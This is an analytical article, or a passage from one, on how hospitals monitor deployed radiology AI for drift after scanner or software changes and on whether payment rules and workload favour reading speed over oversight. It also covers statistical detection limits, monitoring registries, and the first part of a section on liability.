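A scanner upgrade can impair the performance of an AI tool that has not itself changed. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast screening site that installed a routine software upgrade on its mammography system. The AI then flagged nearly half of all mammograms for recall, three times as many as before, because the upgrade had altered the contrast and processing of the images. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues calculated in *Impact of Different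 Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023) that with a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

A change that large is hard to overlook, but a new machine can also make a tool flag fewer mammograms. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial tool on 22,673 past mammograms from three models of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The tool scores each mammogram out of 100, and the median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. With the same threshold for all three, the tool flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms but only 5.0% of the Philips mammograms, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines.

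Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines raised the AI's sensitivity on them from 66% to 77%. These figures rest on only 35 cancers, but Blum and colleagues reasonably suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the tool at any threshold. If a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one, its radiologists would mostly notice fewer alerts, which they might welcome.

Suppliers' updates cause problems too. In another of the Royal College of Radiologists' cases, a hospital compared two versions of a tool that measures lung nodules. The versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. This matters even if both versions are equally accurate, because doctors judge growth by comparing the latest measurement with an earlier one.

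A threshold can also be out of date from the first day. Researchers used data from about 2016 to set the threshold for the silent run of Google's mammography software at 12 NHS sites. In 2023, the software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The researchers noticed this within about two weeks and raised the threshold. A loss of accuracy would have taken much longer to spot, because screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women and the results varied widely from week to week.

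### Mayo Clinic's checks

Mayo Clinic formed its radiology AI team in 2019 and put its first algorithm into full use that year. Systematic monitoring began five years later, in spring 2024, according to Cook and colleagues. Until then, the team often learned of a fault when a radiologist complained that results were missing. The 17 in-house algorithms now have written monitoring plans and checks at three intervals:

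| Interval | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic emails tell IT staff about crashes and heavy memory use. Users report wrong output through the hospital's fault-reporting system. |
| Weekly | Dashboards and charts show the number of runs, failures, scanner settings and patient characteristics. A new scanner model or an unusual value triggers an alert. |
| Yearly | A steering committee requires a review of each algorithm, including users' opinions and an analysis of what its failures have in common. |

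The weekly count of runs revealed silent failures in two algorithms, whose counts had fallen to zero. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain from MRI scans, stopped receiving scans after someone relabelled the image series it needs. Support staff ran it by hand on request until the team fixed the routing rules. The other, which outlines organs for prostate radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change to the hospital's technical systems. The team retired it after the doctor who had proposed it pointed out that another model was already available.

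A yearly review helped solve a third problem. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and at the base of the brain had been crashing more often through much of 2024. Each fault report looked like an isolated case until the team reviewed them together. Most crashes involved a new type of CT scanner and were caused by the large images and thin slices it often produces. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and developed a new model to handle them.

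Imaging specialists correct this algorithm's outlines before doctors use them. Their median turnaround was 19 minutes when the AI had produced an outline and 44 minutes when it had crashed and they had to start from scratch. These figures don't cover radiologists' reading times. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on large images before failing, so a specialist who waited for the result could lose more time than the tool saved.

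Mayo has had more trouble measuring whether anyone uses the output. Algorithms run automatically, so the number of runs overstates use. Four algorithms have accept, rework and reject buttons, but radiologists can also use the output without clicking. Clicks can also overstate use. Clicks on body composition results suddenly jumped because one new user, who wanted the kidney stone results, was clicking on both. Because a click can put information into a patient's record, the team revised its training materials.

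This is one of the few detailed accounts of a hospital monitoring its imaging AI, and it shows that simple counts catch serious faults. It is weaker evidence of collaboration on diagnoses because the algorithms mostly measure or process images. Cook and colleagues report neither sensitivity for any disease nor the share of outputs that radiologists accepted or rejected. For three of the outlining tools, staff save the corrected outline, which gives the team a direct measure of error. A hospital rarely gets such a clear correction for a tool that looks for clots.

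### Why other radiologists weren't monitoring

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. The interviews are therefore better evidence that few tools were in routine use than that hospitals neglected the tools they had. The researchers had looked for radiologists with experience or an interest in AI, so most ordinary departments were probably no further ahead.

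Those who had evaluated a tool mostly compared its output with radiology reports by hand. The most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the work unpaid, and another said the supplier had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to give feedback. Hospitals' privacy rules sometimes kept suppliers from seeing the data they needed.

Several interviewees doubted that a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI would solve the problem. Some users never click it, and one radiologist noted that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose a tool is right on 95 scans out of 100, and radiologists click on half of its errors but only a tenth of its correct answers. The tool would then appear to be right on only 79% of the scans in the log. If radiologists later grew tired of reporting errors, the tool would appear to improve.

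*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a more informative form, on which clinicians can also record the correct label, the reason for any uncertainty, poor image quality and what happened next. These details would make each disagreement easier to study, but clinicians still have to fill in the form. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees had found that coworkers kept reporting errors only if they regularly heard what came of their reports.

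### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (2024) launched a registry, Assess-AI, that needs no button. It works as follows:

1. The hospital sends the AI's results, details of the patient and the examination, and the radiologist's report, without names or other identifying details.
2. A language model reads the report and extracts the radiologist's answer, such as whether there was bleeding in the brain.
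3. The registry calculates how often the AI and the reports agree, and shows the hospital its own rate over time alongside a national figure for the same use.
4. The hospital looks up the cases of disagreement on its own systems and investigates them.

By May 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including brain bleeds, lung clots, collapsed lungs and fractures of the neck, according to the American College of Radiology. It also tracks changes in scanners, scanning protocols and software versions, Axis Imaging News reports, which could help a hospital trace a sudden change to its cause. If agreement falls at one hospital but the national figure holds steady, the fault is probably local, while a fall everywhere suggests a problem with the product.

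A hospital that joins the registry and investigates its disagreements has much of what the last two tests of a collaborative tool require, but enrolment alone doesn't show that a hospital investigates them. Another limitation is that the registry measures agreement, which can stay high while accuracy falls.

### The signed report is a poor answer key

Monitoring systems often treat the signed report as the correct answer. But if the tool is in live use, the radiologist has usually seen the AI's output before signing. If the AI misses a clot and the radiologist then misses it too, the hospital records that the two agreed.

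In an invented example, 100 patients have lung clots. Radiologists accept every clot that the AI finds but catch only a quarter of those it misses, perhaps because they look less carefully at scans without an alert. The tool's sensitivity then falls from 88% to 80%:

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the clot, radiologist agrees | 88 | 80 |
| AI misses the clot, radiologist finds it | 3 | 5 |
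| Both miss the clot | 9 | 15 |
| True sensitivity of the AI | 88% | 80% |
| Sensitivity judged by the reports | 97% | 94% |

The reports make the tool look much better than it is, and they make an eight-point fall look like less than three points. If the radiologists trusted the tool so completely that they caught none of the clots it missed, its measured sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many there were.

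The Royal College of Radiologists suggests auditing a tool first in a silent phase, when clinicians can't see its output, and again in live use, with experts reviewing the disagreements. It says a hospital looking only for change over time may not need to establish the truth about every case, as long as it uses the same method throughout. That advice is risky when comparing the silent phase with live use, because radiologists write their reports without the AI in the silent phase and with it in live use. If their misses in the silent phase were unrelated to the AI's, the tool in the example would appear to improve from 88% to 97% on going live, even though the software hadn't changed.

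### How long a fall takes to detect

Even a hospital that knows every patient's true diagnosis needs many patients to distinguish a real fall in sensitivity from bad luck. Suppose that it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the old sensitivity is *p₀* and the new one is *p₁*, the number of patients with the disease that it needs is approximately:

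n = [1.64 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.64 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 88% to 80%, this gives [1.64 × 0.325 + 0.84 × 0.4]² ÷ 0.0064, or about 118 patients with the disease. A hospital that sees 15 such patients a month needs about eight months to reach that number.

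| Sensitivity falls from 88% to | Patients with the disease needed | Time at 15 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26 | 2 months |
| 80% | 118 | 8 months |
| 85% | 770 | More than 4 years |

In those eight months, the tool would miss about nine more patients than at its old sensitivity, though radiologists might catch some of them.

If the hospital relied on reports like those in the invented example, it would have to detect a fall from 97% to 94%. That would require about 360 patients whose reports mention the disease, which would take 28 months to collect.

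The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly and tests once, after a planned number of patients. If the hospital ran the same test every month, the false alarms would add up. Dolin, Li and colleagues argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) that hospitals should use formal statistical tests for drift, with separate tests for changes in the incoming data and falls in performance. They are right that occasional manual checks are a poor substitute, but even formal tests can't reliably detect a fall in performance with too few patients.

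Pooling data helps when hospitals share the same fault. If a software update lowered sensitivity from 88% to 80% at ten hospitals of this size, their combined data could reveal the fall in less than a month. If a new scanner caused the same fall at only one of them, the pooled sensitivity would drop only to 87.2%, and that hospital would still need eight months of its own data to detect it.

### Better answers and what they cost

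The Royal College of Radiologists prefers checking an AI tool against pathology results or the patient's final outcome rather than the radiologist's report. This works well for cancer if someone links the scans to biopsies and cancer registries. But the results may take months or years to arrive, and a patient whom both the AI and the radiologist cleared seldom has a biopsy. For a small brain bleed that heals by itself, there may never be better evidence than the scan.

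Blind rereading by expert radiologists gives answers sooner. If 5% of patients have the disease, a random sample would need about 2,360 scans to include 118 with the disease. At five minutes a scan and $240 an hour, rereading them would cost about $47,000. Rereading only scans that either the AI or the radiologist flagged would cost less, but it would leave out the cases that both missed. A sample of 500 scans that both had cleared would cost about $10,000 and, in the clot example, contain only four or five missed cases, enough to show that shared misses exist but too few to measure their rate precisely.

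Having radiologists record their answer before they see the AI's is the best routine source of independent answers, and it needs no second reader. A hospital could save time by doing this for a random tenth of scans, but it would then need more than six years to collect 118 patients with the disease. The method also works poorly with triage tools, because their alerts reveal the AI's answer before the radiologist reads the scan. Radiologists working unaided also still miss some disease.

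A hospital can keep a set of past scans with known diagnoses and test each software update on it before switching over. This takes days instead of months because the set already includes scans from patients with the disease. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees suggested that regional imaging networks could help build such sets. The hospital still needs live monitoring, because testing on past scans can't show how a future scanner or a change in patients will affect the tool.

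Another option is to check one AI with others. Stanford researchers describe such a system for brain bleeds in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. A group of other models assesses the same scan, and the system warns the radiologist when they should have low confidence in the main tool's answer. This check doesn't need a signed report and, unlike a monthly audit, can help the patient whose scan is being read. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, recommends it for monitoring tools in real time. But models can make the same mistakes, particularly if they were trained on similar scans, so their agreement doesn't prove that the tool is right.

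### FAMOS

In Britain, the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) detects changes instead of checking results against correct answers. It runs inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a shared dashboard, so patients' scans stay at the hospital. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested it at two NHS trusts with two commercial chest X-ray products, in a simulation that used 898 past X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform runs the system.

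FAMOS monitors three things:

- **The images.** Software converts each X-ray into a set of numbers and picks out those that look unusual. At the first trust, it picked out 78 X-rays, and about 90% of them had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning.
- **The AI's answers.** For each finding, a running chart compares the AI's positive results with the number expected from patients' age and sex. It raises an alarm when the evidence suggests that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved.
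- **Agreement between readers and the AI.** Eight readers, four at each trust, accepted or rejected the AI's output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months.

The charts raised four alarms across the two products, including one for too many suspected masses in the middle of the chest. Nobody had changed either product. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some alarms may have been due to chance, given how many charts they ran.

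This kind of chart can reveal large faults, such as the tripling of flags after the mammography upgrade. It would be nearly useless for spotting the fall in sensitivity in the detection example. If the tool has a specificity of 86% and the hospital runs it on 300 scans a month, 15 of them from patients with the disease, a fall in sensitivity from 88% to 80% would reduce flags from about 53 a month to 52.

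Agreement with the AI stayed level at the first trust, where experienced radiographers had set aside time for the task. At the second, where junior radiologists fitted it around their clinical duties, agreement rose from roughly 70% to a little over 80%. According to the paper's summary, this suggests growing automation bias. The paper's discussion section is rightly more careful, because the readers may have learned that the AI was usually correct. One of the four readers agreed with the AI less over time, and no single reader's change was large enough to rule out chance. As with the falling rejection rate in the American study of lung clots, only a comparison with the correct diagnoses could show whether the readers were relying on the AI too much.

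The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to collect the second trust's data after that period, so they could report on the images and the AI's answers at only one of the two sites. Before the tool goes live, a hospital that needs eight months of cases to detect a fall in the tool's performance should agree with its supplier how long the data will be kept.

### Acting on a warning

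Luis and colleagues did not test what a hospital should do after an alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework for this. Each tool has a monitoring plan that specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who has to act if they change and what that person should do. The plans cover whether the system is running, whether it is still accurate and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. An accurate tool that nobody uses would fail the last check, and the hospital could retire it. Keyes and colleagues warn that the effort and cost of monitoring are hard for health systems with limited resources.

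In the Royal College of Radiologists' example of a trigger for review, disagreement between the AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% between two audits. The hospital then reviews the affected cases and monitors the tool more closely until it finds the cause. If performance declines more seriously, it may suspend the tool. A hospital should also investigate an unexplained fall in disagreement, because it could mean that radiologists have stopped checking the AI's results.

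## Whether payment and workload favour speed over oversight

Reviewing disagreements, rereading scans and investigating alarms all take radiologists' time, and a hospital could use that time to report more scans instead. The argument that hospitals will do so runs as follows:

1. Payers pay hospitals for each scan or give them a fixed budget, so faster reading either brings in money or saves it.
2. Saved minutes show up in a department's own figures, and the hospital decides how to use them.
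3. Errors that oversight prevents are hard to see, and preventing them mostly benefits patients.
4. Oversight takes radiologists' time, which is scarce.
5. Hospitals will therefore put the time that AI saves into throughput, the number of scans they report in a given time.

Neither Medicare nor the NHS is known to pay hospitals specifically for monitoring imaging AI, so oversight seems to go unpaid. The claim that payment and workload favour speed is weaker, because AI often saves little or no time and hospitals use it more often to find disease than to write reports faster.

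### How Medicare pays for scans and AI

US payers usually pay for a scan in two parts, one to the hospital for the scanner and staff, and one to the radiologist or their practice for reading the images. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the payment rules for Medicare patients.

Medicare pays a hospital a single amount for each inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. An extra scan earns the hospital nothing, and AI software is normally just a cost. But CMS can approve a temporary add-on payment for a new technology. From October 2026, it pays up to $137.53 for each case that involves a CT triage tool from Aidoc, Mercy's supplier. That is 65% of the tool's average cost of about $212 a case.

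This is far more than the $12.50 a scan, including staff, in the invented budget for one tool. The gap exists partly because it is hard to work out a cost per case for software sold by subscription, and CMS has asked for advice on how to do it.

Such add-ons will be harder to get. Aidoc's tool qualified through an easier route for devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation. CMS is closing that route from the next round of applications, so every applicant will have to show that its technology substantially improves diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers will have a reason to measure benefits before they apply, but the requirement doesn't encourage hospitals to keep measuring them afterwards.

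Medicare pays hospitals for each outpatient service, and some AI analyses have their own billing codes. AAPC's *Tech & Innovation in Healthcare* describes software for analysing plaque in the heart's arteries that costs $1,500 per patient. CMS counted this as a cost of the service in its proposals for 2026.

According to the *CY2026 HOPPS Final Rule Preliminary Summary*, Medicare still had no comprehensive policy for paying for AI diagnostic software in 2026. In July, CMS proposed its first standard payment structure, called "Software as a Medical Service". Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* reports that the proposal covered 36 codes, including estimates of blood flow in the heart and of fracture risk from CT scans. CMS called the plan interim and worried that charging for each use, or "click", could invite abuse. It issued the final 2027 outpatient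 rules in November. *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS softened most of the changes hospitals had opposed but still adopted them. The details of the software plan may therefore differ from the July version.

Medicare is more willing to pay for measurements than for detection. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola said that measurement software is making progress in outpatient payment. But in *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), from the same outlet, she explained that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is reluctant to pay for AI that detects lung nodules because the codes it already uses to pay radiologists may cover that work.

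The American College of Radiology (2026) took a similar view in its comments on the July proposal, warning against separate payment for software that makes doctors more efficient without giving the patient a distinct service. It also complained that suppliers had marketed two billing codes, meant for assessing the cancer risk of lung nodules, for use with ordinary detection and measurement tools. If the complaint is accurate, suppliers, at least, respond quickly to what Medicare will pay for.

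Patients often pay part of outpatient fees themselves, including fees for AI. Some US clinics also sell an AI reading of a mammogram as an optional extra that insurance doesn't cover. Private insurers have paid for AI mainly under plans that restrict access to doctors less. In the insurance claims that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 44% of patients had a plan that let them choose among many doctors, while 12% were in a health maintenance organisation, which controls access more tightly. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how many people had each kind of plan.

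### How the NHS pays

English hospital trusts get much of their money through contracts with a large fixed sum, plus payments that depend on how much planned care they provide. A trust that reads scans faster won't necessarily earn more, but it can shorten its backlog or spend less on outside companies that read scans for it.

Grants funded chest AI. The first round averaged about £320,000 for each of the 66 trusts, and seems not to have depended on whether a trust could monitor the AI. The next £20 million must cover every trust in England. A trust that wants to monitor its tool after a grant runs out will presumably have to pay from its ordinary budget.

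| Who gets the money | Usual payment | Extra money for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital, admitted patients | One payment for the stay | Temporary add-on for a few products |
| US hospital, outpatients | A fee for each service | Separate fees for some measurements and risk scores |
| US radiologist or practice | A fee for each scan read | Usually none for detection |
| English NHS trust | Contracts with a large fixed element | Grants to introduce chest AI |

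### Paying for use but not for monitoring

All the payments in the last column reward a hospital for buying or using AI, so a hospital that reviews every disagreement gets the same money as one that reviews none.

The American College of Radiology told the FDA that US providers receive no dedicated payment for monitoring. But in its August 2026 letter to CMS, the College asked for a separate category for AI in hospitals' cost reports, not for a dedicated payment. That could help indirectly, because CMS bases many outpatient fees on the costs that hospitals report. If hospitals recorded their spending on monitoring in that category, fees might eventually rise to cover it.

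But the fee would reflect costs across all hospitals, so a hospital that did no monitoring would still receive it and could keep the money it saved. The College also wanted the new category to cover only AI that qualifies for a separate fee. This would leave out most detection tools, which need monitoring just as much.

A payer could do better by paying extra only to hospitals that show they monitor their tools. In the hypothetical budget, the data scientist and the case reviews cost $3.50 a scan, about 2.5% of the maximum add-on for Aidoc's tool. The payer would have to ask for evidence that hospitals had investigated disagreements, not just proof that they had enrolled in a registry.

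Another option is to make hospitals share the cost of poor outcomes, so that they lose money when a tool misses disease or causes needless tests. When CMS sought comments in 2025 on paying for software, it asked what it could learn from such arrangements. The question may soon become more pressing because, according to *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026), guaranteed payments could boost the adoption of AI devices and change how doctors deliver care. If those payments come without a duty to monitor, hospitals will have more tools to oversee without more staff to oversee them.

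### Who gains from faster reading

Hospitals in the United States do not always profit from faster reading. A radiology practice that earns a fee for each scan gains directly if its radiologists read more of them. The hospital gains if it employs the radiologists, or if slow reading limits how many patients it can scan. Otherwise, much of the benefit of the time saved goes to the practice.

Medicare can also take back some of the gain. According to the *CY 2026 PFS Final Rule Review*, it cut the "work" values of most services not based on time by 2.5% for 2026. These values determine how much of a fee pays for the doctor's own work. CMS called the cut an "efficiency adjustment" and believed the services had been overvalued. A radiologist would need to read about 2.6% more scans to earn the same from that part of the fee. *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports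 a further cut to doctors' payments. These cuts put pressure on radiologists to read more scans whether or not they use AI.

It is less certain that higher fees lead hospitals to do more scans. CMS argued that they do when it proposed lower payments for scans without contrast dye at some hospital sites away from the main campus. The American College of Radiology replied that imaging had grown faster at sites that already received the lower rates. The College represents the people who would lose money, and the faster growth could have other causes, but its reply is still a reason not to assume that higher fees mean more scans.

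### Mitchell Katz and the cost of radiologists

A hospital can also save money by employing fewer radiologists. Mitchell Katz is the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, with 11 hospitals. On 25 March 2026, he told a panel that hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

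Katz gave two reasons. Radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging has grown, and AI could let hospitals screen more women for breast cancer. The AI would read first, and radiologists would check only the scans it found abnormal. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital with tight margins, agreed and said it would be a "game-changer".

Under Katz's plan, no doctor would examine the scans that the AI cleared. David Lubarsky, chief executive of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same panel that when his network's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. That rate sounds better than it is because breast cancer is uncommon. If five or six women in 1,000 have it, a program that cleared everybody would be wrong only 50 to 60 times in 10,000. Three would still be a good result if the network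 checked properly for missed cancers, but the figure doesn't show how many healthy women the AI flags.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths, and that hospitals will cut costs at patients' expense as long as it is legal. His prediction of harm goes too far for screening mammograms. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the AI alone would have found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, although radiologists still reviewed every flagged scan. His alarm is easier to justify for scans that can show dozens of different conditions.

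Jack Brunner, director of radiology for the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services, replied that radiology labour makes up less than 1% of the $9.2 billion annual budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. The county's hospitals have a largely fixed income, so any gain from AI has to come from lower costs, but replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year. The department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

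Brunner is right that this wouldn't rescue the department's finances, but a chief executive could reasonably want part of the $92 million. The financial excuse for neglecting oversight is also weaker at this scale, because the $250,000 a year in the invented budget for one tool would be about 0.003% of Los Angeles County's health budget. Brunner also called for continued monitoring after a hospital introduces AI, because of drift.

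The exchange shows that some hospital leaders are openly willing to give up a radiologist's reading to save money and screen more people. It doesn't show how common that view is, and Katz was asking for a rule change, not describing what his hospitals do.

### Whether AI saves time

If AI saves no time, the hospital has none to divert. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census suggests that AI is not reducing radiologists' workloads overall, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. The best result was for drafting reports, but only 24% of the departments that used AI for this said it had reduced their workload. Since 11% of departments use AI to draft reports, fewer than 3% of all departments reported that doing so reduced their workload.

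These answers don't establish whether AI saves time. If the throughput argument is right, a department that reads each scan faster will fill the time with more scans, so its radiologists will be as busy as before and report no relief. The census also found that departments lack the staff time to introduce, monitor and evaluate AI, so some of the time saved may go into running the software.

In *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of the AI's detections are real. Andrew Moriarity, who leads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One, a City University of New York journalism site, that AI gives him more decisions to make every day. Langlotz expects more from tools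 that help write reports. One of these, made by Rad AI, reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, though the figure appears to come from the company.

#### Two hospitals in Beijing

The savings may also take time to appear. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, studied 185,044 CT reports at two large Beijing hospitals. Both had introduced AI that finds and measures lung nodules and writes text about them. The researchers timed junior radiologists from loading the images to submitting a draft, which a senior radiologist then reviewed. They compared chest CT with other CT scans, which the same 74 radiologists read and the AI could not affect.

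| Average minutes per report | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Anzhen, chest CT | 9.2 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Beijing Anzhen, other CT | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Tsinghua Changgung, chest CT | 6.1 | 7.2 | No data |
| Tsinghua Changgung, other CT | 7.7 | 7.9 | No data |

By the second year, Anzhen's radiologists had cut their time on chest CT by 28%, while other scans took as long as before. At Changgung, chest CT became 0.9 minutes slower relative to other scans, which could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that Anzhen's more experienced radiologists adapted faster. The pandemic may also explain part of the gain if it brought Anzhen more chest scans that were quick to report, but adjusting for where patients came from made little difference to the overall result.

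The study's main result combines the hospitals and finds that AI made drafting 0.86 minutes slower. That figure is misleading, and the separate results for each hospital are a much better guide. Anzhen, where chest CT already took longer before the AI was introduced, supplied 21% of the chest reports from before the AI and 75% of those from after it. Even if the AI had changed nothing at either hospital, this shift would have made chest reports appear about 1.8 minutes slower relative to other scans. The statistical model allowed for general differences between the hospitals, but apparently not for chest CT being slower than other CT at Anzhen and faster at Changgung.

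Liu and colleagues calculate that a saving like Anzhen's would free two hours for a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans a day. They suggest using the time for more scans, shorter waits and complex cases. They don't suggest using it to check the AI, although they call for evaluating AI throughout its life.

#### A Swiss imaging network

Antonopoulos reported in the RSNA's *Daily Bulletin* in 2025 that turnaround times at the 3R Swiss Imaging Network fell by between 16% (knee MRI) and 33% (X-rays of injuries). The analysis covered nearly 400,000 scans that AI processed at 20 centres between January 2021 and June 2025.

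The AI may not have caused all of the improvement in turnaround. Only one in five of its results was ready before the radiologist reported the scan, so the rest can't have sped up the reading. Other changes in the network over those four and a half years could also have shortened turnaround. The head of the network's research and development presented the results, and the report doesn't mention a comparison group. Radiologists' opinions differed sharply by tool. On a scale of willingness to recommend a tool, from −100 to +100, AI for injury X-rays scored +65 and AI for spine MRI scored −55.

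### Errors that nobody sees

A department can count its reports every day, but to learn that oversight prevented an error, someone has to compare the AI's answer, the radiologist's answer and the patient's later diagnosis. If a review leads the hospital to fix a tool that was missing clots, the patients whose clots the tool then finds will never know that the review helped them, and the benefit may not appear in the hospital's accounts.

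However, hospitals do notice some benefits of accuracy and can make money from them. The white paper that Mercy commissioned has 50,000 new findings in its title. In the United States, a new finding often leads to more scans, appointments and operations, which the hospital can bill for. A missed diagnosis can also lead to a lawsuit.

A US hospital that earns income from follow-up has a reason to buy AI that finds more disease, but only a weak reason to monitor it. Monitoring uncovers false alarms, and eliminating them may reduce the hospital's income from unnecessary follow-up. An NHS trust has more reason to count false alarms, since each one can take up a CT appointment that another patient needs.

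### What to do with 49 minutes

Suppose that drafts save a radiologist 29.4 seconds on each of 100 radiographs, the published average at Northwestern. That frees 49 minutes, which the department could use in any of these ways:

| Use of the time | Time for each | Number in 49 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Report more radiographs with AI drafts | 159.8 seconds | 18 |
| Reread radiographs without seeing the draft or the report | 138 seconds | 21 |
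| Review disagreements with the AI | 5 minutes | 9 |

If each radiograph brings in $10 (an invented figure), the 18 extra reports earn $180 and shorten the queue that day. The 21 rereadings earn nothing, and most of them will confirm the original report. A manager will find the extra reports much easier to justify at the end of the month.

Over 20,000 radiographs, the same saving comes to 163 hours. The invented budget for overseeing one tool on that many scans included 325 hours of radiologists' time, about twice as much. Most of those hours are fixed, so oversight takes less time per scan as volume rises. If one scan in 20 needs a five-minute review, the time saved matches the time spent on oversight at about 60,000 radiographs a year. With the lower average saving of 18.5 seconds, which gives busy radiologists more weight, that point rises to about 250,000. Northwestern's software checked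 97,651 X-rays in under three months, so a system of that size could save enough time to cover oversight if its radiologists used drafts for nearly everything, but a single hospital probably couldn't.

Oversight can rely less on radiologists than this suggests. They account for $78,000 of the $250,000 budget, and a registry such as Assess-AI can find the disagreements automatically. But a doctor still has to decide who was right, and the UK alone is short of 2,300 radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

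None of the studies described so far tracked how the time saved by AI was used. At the US system that introduced AI for lung clot scans, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, but that doesn't show that the AI caused the increase. Capio St Göran in Stockholm used the saved time to improve working hours and shorten waits, and the department kept measuring its results. Hospitals therefore don't have to favour speed over oversight, at least when a tool saves as much work as Capio's.

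### When speed protects patients

Hospitals' AI purchases suggest that they want more than speed. In the UK census, about five times as many departments used AI to help interpret images as to draft reports, even though drafting was the use that most often reduced workload. Drafting tools are also newer, so this could change. Some suppliers emphasise detection. Prashant Warier, the founder of Qure.ai, told Issue Number One that his company's tools are more about early diagnosis than reducing workload. Radiologists in the Swiss network most often valued AI for protecting against errors and saving time.

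This is good evidence that hospitals don't care only about speed, but it doesn't show that they favour oversight. A hospital can buy a tool to catch more cancers and never check whether it does. The lack of payment for checking is a bigger incentive problem than a preference for speed, because even a hospital that puts accuracy first has to fund the checking itself.

Speed can also be the safer choice. When scans wait for days, a patient with an unsuspected lung clot may come to harm before anyone opens the images. A department with a backlog like that may do more good by reading 18 more scans than by rereading 21 old ones.

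The LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays showed that faster reading doesn't always get patients diagnosed sooner. A tool that has become less accurate can also harm patients faster than a backlog does, because it affects every scan it processes. The need for speed during a shortage is therefore a good reason to limit oversight, but not to abandon it.

If a department set aside 10 of the 49 minutes saved, the radiologist could review two disagreements and still report 14 more radiographs. Over 200 working days, that would add up to 400 reviewed cases.

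## Law, liability and scans that no radiologist reads

Payers give hospitals little reason to check their AI, so the law may have to provide one. As of late 2026, US and EU law made a qualified person responsible for a diagnosis but rarely required proof that they had examined the scan properly.

### Who signs in the United States

State laws reserve medical diagnosis for licensed professionals. Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram and to be named on the report. Mitchell Katz, who wants AI to clear mammograms on its own, would first need those rules changed.

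FDA clearance lets a company sell software for a stated use, often a narrow one, but doesn't affect who may sign the report. According to a petition for lighter rules, described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, manufacturers often offer US hospitals much less than their products can do. Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist at Rad AI, writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that current products are approved only to support clinical decisions and that their makers disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. Rad AI's customers are radiologists, so Seth has a commercial interest in their not being replaced.

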